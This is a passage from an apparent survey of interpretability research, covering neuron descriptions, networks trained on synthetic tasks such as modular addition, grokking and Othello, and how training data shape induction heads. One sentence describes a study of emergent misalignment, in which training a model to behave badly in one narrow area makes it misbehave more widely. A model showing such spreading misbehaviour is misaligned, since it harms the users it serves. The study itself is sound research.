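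The 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model also looks less impressive with the shared expert included. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched, and counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

A separate problem is that a neuron in an expert may look selective because the router has already chosen which tokens reach it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard method of grouping similar vectors, and measured selectivity within those groups. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity seems to come from sorting the tokens first. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and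 inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

The replication challenges a claim about sparsity but does not test the 90% estimate. A neuron can have one clear function even if the model uses hundreds of thousands of others at the same time. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the estimate.

### Describing the parts and explaining the whole

Several prominent researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay, which some readers called a historic moment for science. *Media Monitor* relays their objections from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found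 the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

Potts's first complaint has less force now, because it came before the studies of November 2026. The causal tests by Tigges and colleagues, and by Shone and Dunlap, provide stronger evidence than a hunch. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. Cammarata's figure of 90% of neurons having a clear job is compatible with Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% of a model being understood, because Cammarata's measures whether people can describe the units. Hilton's measures whether they understand the computation that the units perform together, and ARC sets a very strict standard for that.

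The evidence for the first claim is now fairly good, at least for strongly active neurons in the models tested so far, but it gives only limited support to the second. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had an accurate label, a person who wanted to know why the model chose a particular word would still have to consider 286,000 active neurons at that position alone, along with the connections between them. Attribution methods could pick out the most important ones, as Arora and colleagues do, but that would again explain one behaviour at a time. Cammarata accepts that the essay's good news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

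Errors in the descriptions could also add up. If descriptions replaced all the neurons at once, each prediction would depend on the imperfect predictions before it, so recovering 73% of the damage from one missing neuron is weak evidence of how well that would work. Replacing them all would be a much better test of whether the descriptions together explain the model, but it would cover only the MLP layers. A complete catalogue of neurons would leave out induction heads, for example, because they are attention heads.

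A full explanation must also work on inputs that nobody has tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that Goodfire's results depend on which texts Goodfire used, and proposes harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The author also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. That would be a demanding test for neuron descriptions, because a reader who sees that a passage is about Colorado can guess that the model may write "Denver" without knowing about the Colorado neuron.

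## Small models trained on synthetic tasks

Researchers can't check an explanation of a production model against a known correct answer. Many therefore study small networks trained on synthetic tasks, where the data come from a rule the researchers wrote.

### Why researchers write their own data

When a language model correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or it may have memorised the answer to the same question in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in their *Physics of Language Models* series, point out that deleting such questions and retraining would not show which happened, because a version in French or in broken English might remain. They invented people to ask about because controlled experiments on internet data are so difficult. Desai, Guo and Sengamedu (2024), in *LoLaMeMe*, also attribute the difficulty of understanding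 language models to the size of the training datasets and to "ever-lingering doubts of train-test overlap".

With a synthetic task, researchers can make sure that no test example appears in the training data, and can vary one property of the data while holding the others fixed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) uses artificial "worlds" to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it misbehave more widely. The experimenters independently set how similar two tasks are, how hard they are and what the model learned earlier, three factors whose effects are difficult to separate in natural text. They could also change the pretraining data, which would take far too much computation with an existing large model.

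Small networks are also cheap to retrain. Training one model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000, according to Part 4.2 of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models*. At that price, Allen-Zhu tried several learning rates but did not repeat runs with new random seeds. Runs on synthetic tasks, with networks of up to 100 million parameters, cost 100 to 1,000 times less.

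Another reason to use synthetic tasks is that researchers can choose ones with textbook solutions, so they know what to look for inside the network. Allen-Zhu and Li argue in Part 1 of the series that researchers can only show that a network carries out an algorithm if they have a well-defined algorithm to compare it with. No such algorithm is known for most of the impressive things language models do. Even on a synthetic task, the network may find a different solution from the textbook one, as Wen and colleagues' bracket models did.

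### Addition on a circle

The best-known example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 7, the sum of 5 and 4 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to do this with p = 113, which gives only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They trained the network on 30% of these and tested it on the rest, so they could check its behaviour on every input.

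The network learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The algorithm is then:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of two points on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the points by multiplying their coordinates:

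   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score is therefore cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). It reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is the case only for the right answer. For p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, the scores are:

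| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With p = 113, a single frequency gives too small a margin. At k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its two neighbours 0.998. The network increases the margin by adding the scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its two neighbours about −2.

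### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. They then tested the account by ablation. Removing any one of the five from the network's output greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula built from waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. Replacing all 433 neurons with their formulas at once raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

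This is much stronger evidence than researchers have for any large model. Autoencoder reconstructions made GPT-4's predictions much worse, whereas the simplified version of this network sometimes did better than the original. The percentages exaggerate the differences, though, because the network's loss was already close to zero. The formulas also leave out 79 neurons, and other networks trained on the same task may use a different algorithm.

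### Grokking

The network learned its training examples quickly but did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to solving unseen examples "grokking". According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some suspected that grokking happened only in transformers until others found it in different kinds of network.

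Since Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could go back and measure how much of it the network was using at each point in training. They called their two measurements progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the wave algorithm takes shape.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are missing. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as it comes to rely on the waves.

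These measures showed three phases of training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the wave algorithm was already forming. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and the test loss suddenly dropped. The jump in accuracy therefore came after most of the new mechanism had formed.

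Weight decay seems to drive this process, because the wave algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure. Barez and colleagues describe a related theory, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has grokked returns to memorising when trained further on too little data.

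Progress measures have a serious practical limitation because researchers must understand the finished mechanism before they can define them. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok, and their measures apply only to this kind of task. Still, the experiment shows that gradual changes inside a network can produce a sudden change in behaviour. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the reverse, that the smooth loss curves of language models with up to 6 billion parameters are the sum of many fairly abrupt drops on individual tokens. They tried their analysis on synthetic data first because they could set its mix of easy and hard examples.

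### Board games

A board game has exact rules, so researchers can calculate the position after every move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on games with any of the four openings.

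They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Nonlinear probes recovered the board with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but linear ones were wrong at least 20% of the time, which seemed to count against the idea that features are directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had been trained with the wrong labels. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained with player and opponent labels were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding one of the directions they found to the activations also changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board.

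Even so, the board does not explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the network often settles on the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable, so it may also use shortcuts. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar board features.

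### Finding a path through a tree

Path-finding lets researchers control how many steps of reasoning a problem takes. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find the path from the root of a random 16-node tree to a given end point, with the tree's connections listed in shuffled order. The network had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. It found the correct path in 99.7% of trees that were not in its training data.

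The network works backwards from the goal. The first layer attaches each node's parent to that node. Each later layer can then look up the parent of the node it has reached, much as an induction head does, so the network climbs one level per layer, up to a total of five. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the head should have reached the same node in both. For paths of up to five steps, the replacement preserved nearly all of the network's performance.

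On longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the results at token positions it no longer needs. If that is not enough, it favours child nodes that are not dead ends. So even a tiny network trained on a clean task can combine a proper algorithm with rules of thumb. Brinkmann and colleagues do not know whether large language models use similar mechanisms. They made the task easier to analyse by giving each node one token as a parent and a different one as a child. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical follow-up, studies transformers that write out their intermediate steps on the same kind of problem.

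### Invented languages and facts

Invented grammars let researchers study nested structure, which real sentences also have. In Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li used rules that replace each symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. After six rounds, this gives a string of up to 729 symbols, made from only three different symbols in the hardest languages. Short stretches are ambiguous, so working out the string's structure requires considering all of it. A grammar based on real English was too easy for their purposes, since models with about 100,000 parameters could learn it.

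Their networks were trained only on the finished strings, but linear probes could recover the hidden higher-level symbols almost perfectly. The attention patterns resembled dynamic programming, the textbook method, which solves short stretches first and then joins them. The evidence for this algorithm is weaker than the evidence for the hidden symbols because it relies on attention patterns, which Wen and colleagues showed can be misleading.

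Part 3.1 studies how models learn facts, using biographies of 100,000 invented people with details such as birthday, university and employer. After learning the biographies, the model is trained to answer questions about half of the people and tested on the other half, so it can't have memorised the answers from earlier questions. Its accuracy depends heavily on how varied the biographies were. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts this dataset because no fact in it follows from another, so remembering can be studied separately from reasoning.

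Part 4.1 of the series (Allen-Zhu, 2025) uses synthetic tasks to compare network designs. Allen-Zhu argues that natural text mixes too many skills, and that chance can change a modest model's benchmark scores by 2 to 4%, as much as many supposed improvements. Part 4.1 therefore uses five tasks that each test one skill. In one, the model reads a shuffled list of links between items and must name the item a given number of steps along the chain, without writing out the intermediate steps. Transformers could manage two to four times as many steps when given a lightweight layer that mixes each token with the three before it. Later runs on real text also favoured this design. Most of this work measures what networks can learn, so it explains much less about their mechanisms than the studies of addition and path-finding do.

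### Simple stories and built-in circuits

TinyStories, a 2023 dataset by Eldan and Li, is closer to ordinary language. It consists of short stories that large language models wrote using words a young child would know. *BeyondWeb* (2025) credits it with early evidence that such text can train small language models from scratch. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write fluent stories from it. Researchers control the vocabulary and subjects, but they do not know the full rule behind the data because a language model wrote the stories.

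Other projects let researchers choose the mechanism itself. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers presented in 2023, translates a human-written program into transformer weights. Researchers can then test whether an interpretability method recovers the program. These weights look very different from trained ones, so a method that works on them might fail on trained networks. InterpBench, from 2024, reduces this problem by training networks to use a chosen circuit. Such networks are good for testing methods, but they can't show what a network would have learned by itself.

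### What researchers give up

Most obviously, synthetic tasks lack the richness of real text. Desai and colleagues object that the usual tasks involve only a few operations, while language requires many more and a large store of facts. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) criticises many such tasks for using flat sequences that lack the nested structure of language. Both works propose richer synthetic data.

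Richer data make it harder to vary one thing at a time. Desai and colleagues trained models on small programs in which some variables had fixed values that the models had to remember. The models did very badly on programs that gave every value in the prompt, and the researchers suspected that memorising the values had kept the models from learning the operations. Models trained only on programs without remembered values did much better, but their training set was also far larger, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

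Synthetic data can teach a network something useful for language, but this does not show that the network uses the same mechanisms for the synthetic task and for language. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained models on grids of cells that change according to local rules before training them on real text, which lowered the models' perplexity by up to 6%. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, found that some of the benefit of synthetic training can come from crude properties of the weights. They drew new weights at random, matching only the average and spread of each group of trained weights, which gave 39% of the benefit of training on natural text.

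A network that learns a single task also does not have to share its weights among many skills. The modular-addition network has 128 dimensions for only 113 numbers, so it has little need for superposition. Based on Méloux and colleagues' results, it might also have a larger number of valid explanations than a network of the same size with more to learn.

Small networks also can't show how large models do things that small ones can't. But training data matter too. Allen-Zhu gave models the birth years of three people, said which of them shared a birth year with each of three others, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. The 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on real text were right only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Much smaller networks can follow longer chains of this kind when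 their training data teach that one skill. A small network trained on a synthetic task is therefore quite different from a scaled-down language model.

Researchers also tend to choose tasks they expect to be able to explain. Allen-Zhu and Li say they picked grammars with a clear layered structure to get the cleanest possible results. This is sensible for a first study, but success on such tasks is weak evidence that researchers can explain knowledge that no short rule captures, such as Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons. The invented biographies are closer to that case, because their facts are mostly random. Researchers can explain how a network stores and retrieves these facts, but a full account would still have to list them.

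## Experiments that change only the training data

Researchers can in principle describe a network's mechanisms from its weights alone, because the weights determine what it computes. The training data help explain why those mechanisms formed, and so help predict whether another model will have them. They also help researchers choose which inputs to study. Outsiders can rarely inspect or change a production model's data, so the best evidence comes from smaller experiments that change one property of the data and keep the rest of the training fixed.

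### What developers disclose

Companies that sell access to closed models generally publish neither the weights nor the training text. Developers of open-weight models publish the finished weights but usually not the data. *Olmo 3* (2025), which introduces a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, contrasts open-weight models with fully open ones such as Olmo, Marin and Apertus, whose developers also release the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Sometimes developers do not publish the base model, the version before post-training, either. This is the case for Qwen3-32B, whose neurons Cammarata and colleagues audited, so outsiders cannot check which of its neurons changed in post-training.

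Partial disclosure does not help much. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, compares a model trained on that corpus with StableLM 2. Its developers had said that they trained StableLM 2 on two passes through 2 trillion tokens, but had not said what kinds of text the tokens came from.

Developers also choose how to turn raw text into training data. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) lists some of these choices: how heavily to sample each source, how to filter for quality, how to remove exact and near duplicates, and how many times to go through each dataset. Some developers also have other language models rewrite documents, and many add a late stage of pretraining on specially chosen text. Several rounds of post-training follow, each with its own data.

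If a production model had unusually weak induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, its training text might have contained too few repeated phrases or too many duplicate documents, or the developers might have trained it on short passages. The experiments below show that each of these can weaken induction heads. Researchers could not tell which one was responsible by examining the finished heads, and could find out only by retraining the model.

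### Learning from the context or in the weights

A model can store information in its weights during training or read it from the prompt. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested which properties of the data favour each kind of learning. They trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight image-label pairs, followed by a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels or copy the label from an earlier example of the same character in the sequence.

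The researchers varied how often looking back would help. In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not rely on choosing the most common label. In the other sequences, they chose the images at random. Ordinary text is also bursty, because a rare name that occurs once in an article is likely to occur again.

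They then tested the two kinds of learning separately. For in-context learning, they used two characters that the network had never seen and gave them arbitrary labels, so the network could get the answer only from the context. For in-weights learning, they used familiar characters but left the one to be labelled out of the context, so the network had to rely on what it had learned in training.

More bursty training data improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning, as did raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of characters. It also improved when the same character could have different labels in different sequences, or when drawings of a character varied more. All these changes make memorising labels harder or less useful.

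In these experiments, no network was good at both kinds of learning, although large language models are. Chan and colleagues suspected that the difference came from using every character equally often. They therefore made the probability of the character with rank x proportional to

1 / x^α,

where α sets how skewed the data are. At α = 0, all 12,800 characters (the originals plus rotated and mirrored copies) are equally common. At α = 1, the ten most common ones account for about 29% of draws, and thousands of others are rare. At α = 3, three characters account for 97%.

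With no skew, the networks learned only from context. With a strong skew, they lost this ability and memorised the common characters. At α = 1 they were good at both memorising the common characters and using context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with α close to 1. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and note that the best value may depend on the training setup. Recurrent networks, an older design, never learned from context on the same kind of data, so the architecture matters as well.

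### Why burstiness has this effect

Chan and colleagues measured what their networks could do but did not look for the mechanism. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced their main results in a much simpler network, which had two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small classifier. Reddy used random vectors instead of images and ran every experiment with six random seeds.

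In-context learning appeared abruptly, at the same time as an induction head. To test whether the head was enough to explain the results, Reddy replaced both attention layers with a model that had only two adjustable numbers. One of them, a, controls how strongly each token attends to the token before it. If a token can attend to n positions, the previous one gets a share of

eᵃ / (eᵃ + n − 1).

With eight positions, the share is 1/8 at a = 0 and about 95% at a = 5. The second number controls how strongly the final item attends to a label that followed a matching item. This model, together with the classifier, reproduced all the data's effects on the two kinds of learning.

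Reddy suggests that memorisation and the induction head compete, because whichever forms first brings the loss close to zero and leaves little for the other to reduce. More classes slow down memorisation, while more matching examples in the context speed up the formation of the induction head. When the data are skewed, the network can memorise common items quickly, but a general solution still lowers the loss on the many rare ones. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports a compatible result on a related task, in which networks trained on burstier data tended to skip the phase of memorising pairs.

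A seemingly harmless change to the data could also stop the induction head from forming. Normally, each sequence contained eight of the 32 possible labels, so the network first learned to guess one of those eight. This raised its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8 and apparently prepared it to learn the full solution. Reddy then used only eight labels and put all of them in every sequence, so guessing among the labels in the sequence no longer improved accuracy. Two of the six runs learned the in-context solution, and the other four settled on a worse one. An easy strategy that the finished network no longer uses can therefore help to explain how its mechanism formed. The data did not fully determine the outcome, since the six runs did not all end the same way.

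### Repeated word pairs in text

These networks classified single items, whereas language models predict every next token. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the same question with text. Models trained on longer passages formed induction heads earlier, and the heads were stronger. But lengthening the passages both increases the number of tokens per weight update and puts more repeated word pairs in each passage.

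To isolate the effect of repetition, Aoyama and colleagues kept the passage length and batch size fixed and selected passages with more or fewer repeats. Repetition affected how strong induction heads became but had no clear effect on when they started to form. The timing depended on the number of tokens per update, which is a training setting. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

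They next generated artificial text with word-pair statistics from real English, and controlled two quantities. Frequency is how often a token A turns up again after an earlier "A B". Reliability is how often B then follows. They trained 60 small models on different combinations and found that induction heads form roughly when

reliability > 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

For induction heads to form, B has to follow about 37% of the time at a frequency of 10%, and about 89% of the time at a frequency of 1%. Reliability matters more than the total number of repeats. A frequency of 10% with a reliability of 90% gives as many completed repeats as a frequency of 90% with a reliability of 10%, but only the first produced induction heads. This makes sense, because a head that copies B is of little use if B usually doesn't follow.

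### Repeated documents

Repeats within a passage encourage a model to copy, but training on the same passage many times can damage its ability to do so. Developers repeat data deliberately when they give extra weight to good sources, and accidentally when they fail to remove duplicates. Hernandez and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens. In most runs, the majority of the tokens were unique and the rest came from a small set of repeated text. They varied the size of this set, and therefore how many times it was repeated.

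Repeating part of the training data did little harm when the data was repeated only a few times, or when a tiny set was repeated very many times. The damage was greatest between these extremes. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of training, lowered an 800-million-parameter model's performance on new text to about that of a model half its size.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this with a rough calculation. A model with 800 million parameters has a typical loss of 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million has a loss of 2.2. Suppose the larger model uses half its capacity to memorise the repeated tenth perfectly. Its average training loss is then

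0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly better than 2.0. Training therefore favours memorising, even though the model gets worse at everything else. If the repeated set is too large, the model cannot memorise it, and if it is tiny, memorising it takes little capacity.

Repeated data harmed the models' ability to copy text more than their general performance. The researchers tested copying on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, repeated 11 times. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data and was repeated at the most damaging frequency, some models copied only as well as normal models a third of their size, although their general loss was no worse than that of normal models 15% smaller. Their scores on a standard measure of induction heads corresponded to an average reduction in size of 32%. In one comparison of two-layer models, the normal model gave the ending "ley"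 a probability of 92% when "Dursley" appeared for the second time, while the model trained on repeated data gave it 10%.

Hernandez and colleagues' experiment links a property of the data to a particular mechanism, but less precisely than Reddy's does. They examined a two-layer model and could not tell whether its induction head had become less active or other heads were interfering with it.

### Rephrased facts

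Training data also affect where a model stores what it memorises. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this with their invented biographies, changing only how the text presented the facts. After pretraining, they again trained the model on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
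| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The model trained on single biographies memorised them almost perfectly, word for word, but mostly could not use them to answer questions. Increasing its size to 682 million parameters did not solve the problem, even after it had been trained on each biography 1,350 times.

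To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to predict all six facts in a biography from the model's activations just before each fact appeared. When the training data had one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time or less until just before the text named the employer, when its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding sequence of birth date, home town and university, so a question that gave only the name could not retrieve it. When the training data had five varied biographies per person, with the facts in shuffled order, the probe was almost perfect before the first fact, so the model had linked the employer directly to the name.

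A probe can find information that a model does not use, but here the probe results rose and fell with the model's accuracy on questions, which makes the explanation more convincing. The result also limits what researchers can conclude from a model's ability to recite a text, because two models could both recite a biography perfectly and store its contents in quite different ways.

The order of training mattered too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into pretraining from the start, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% even with only one biography per person. In another experiment, they varied the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities, and accuracy also improved for people with just one biography. So a model's ability to retrieve a fact about one person may depend partly on texts about other people, which someone looking only for documents that mention that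 person would miss.

### Tracing a head to its training samples

All these studies started with a property of the data and observed its effects. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead started with an attention head and looked for the training samples that shaped it. Their method estimates how much the head's performance would change if training gave a sample slightly more weight.

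The basic idea follows from how training works. An update on sample z moves the weights a small step in the direction −∇L(z), where L is the loss and ∇ means the gradient. If f is a score for how well the head does its job, the update changes f by approximately −∇L(z)·∇f times the step size. Chen and colleagues use a refined version,

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f,

where the matrix H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. They approximate H, because computing it exactly would take far too long, and calculate everything for the head's own weights only.

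Influence scores are estimates, so Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They kept the original settings, data order and random seeds, and intervened only during the period when the heads form. In some runs they cancelled the updates from the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, and in others they added extra copies of these samples. As controls, they did the same with randomly chosen samples.

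Removing the influential samples delayed or weakened induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form faster. The random changes had little effect. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX, database records and strings of meaningless repeated characters. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' findings. It does not contradict the results on repeated documents, because repetition inside a sample rewards copying from the context, while repeating a whole sample too many times rewards memorising it.

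The influential samples mainly changed how fast the induction heads formed. Models with and without the samples eventually reached similar scores, and the heads continued to develop even when the researchers cancelled the updates from 95% of the samples in a period. Chen and colleagues describe the influential samples as necessary for the heads to develop, but these results suggest a weaker conclusion. In this case, the mechanism's cause was a widespread property of the text rather than a few documents.

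In-context learning rose and fell together with the induction heads in these runs. Chen and colleagues see this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, though they acknowledge that other factors may be involved. Repetitive text could also train other mechanisms for using context, so changing the data is a less precise intervention than ablating a head.

The findings carried over between small models. Chen and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate text with the same patterns as the influential samples for the smallest Pythia model. Adding this text to the training data raised induction-head scores by 10 to 16% in all four model sizes.

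Wang and colleagues compared training runs of larger models with different random seeds and found that the loss on a given token fell at about the same time in each run. They conclude that when a model learns to predict a token depends more on the text than on noise in the optimisation. However, they measured only losses, and models that learn the same tokens at the same time could still use different mechanisms.

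### The text that the analyst chooses

Researchers also choose the text on which they study a finished model, and that choice can change their conclusions about the same model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

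Each dataset on its own would have supported a clear but different label. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. They found a recognisable pattern in over 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives two main reasons why the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest a different pattern in each dataset. Sentences from the paper's four datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region in each dataset. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the top ten tend to resemble each other even if the direction has no general meaning. Random directions produced patterns about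 as often as neurons did, so a set of similar top examples is weak evidence that a neuron's label is right.

The result applies less directly to MLP neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, not a hidden unit in an MLP layer. An MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, which makes it more likely to represent something specific. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token are also less likely to produce the illusion, and checks its examples on a varied corpus. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly only in one kind of text.

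Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. The advice is good but harder to follow when the training data are secret. Someone studying a production model cannot know whether the chosen datasets cover the kinds of text that shaped a given neuron, or whether the neuron is used mainly on a kind of text that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Models with open data

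Open-data models remove some of these difficulties. Chen and colleagues were able to run their retraining experiments on Pythia because they could reproduce its original training and change only selected samples. *OLMo* (2024) came with its full pretraining corpus, more than 500 checkpoints and tools that show which text the model saw at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) extended this to models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and *Olmo 3* covers every stage of development. It also includes versions for studying how pretraining data affect later reinforcement learning, which outsiders cannot investigate with only a finished model. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model performs about as well as Qwen3-32B, so full openness is no longer limited to weak models.

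Checkpoints help only if developers save them at the right time. Induction heads form after 64 million to 3 billion tokens of training, according to studies cited by Aoyama and colleagues. The earliest checkpoint of the original OLMo came after 4 billion tokens, so the heads had probably formed by then. Aoyama and colleagues found that Pythia was the only available model family with early enough checkpoints.

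Open data also let users search for the sources of a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches trillions of training tokens for the longest passages that match the output word for word. Requiring exact matches makes the search fast but easy to defeat. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens but became ineffective beyond about 15, because each new name broke the match.

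Even an exact match between an output and a training document does not show that the document caused the output, because the model might have written the same words without it. A document can also affect how a model handles a fact without mentioning that fact, as the experiment with celebrities shows. Matching text is a good way to find documents that may have influenced an output, but only retraining can show what difference they made.

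Even when training data are open, retraining can be too expensive. At Allen-Zhu's price of roughly $100,000 for one run of an 8-billion-parameter model, testing ten possible causes would cost around $1 million, before repeating any run with a new seed. Chen and colleagues calculated influence scores for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but could not afford to retrain them. The highest-scoring samples looked plausible, but nobody has tested whether removing them would change the heads.

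Results from an open model are also only indirect evidence about a closed one. If researchers found which text gave OLMo a particular feature, and then found a similar feature in Claude, they could reasonably suspect that the same kind of text produced it. But different data can lead to similar features, and outsiders could not check without Anthropic's training data.

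## Experiments that change only the optimiser, the settings or the random seed

Complete access to a production model's training data would not be enough to predict its mechanisms, because training on the same data can produce different mechanisms. The best evidence comes from small networks that researchers retrain on fixed data, changing only a setting, the optimiser or the random seed. Much of this evidence comes from networks trained on modular addition.

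### The Clock and the Pizza

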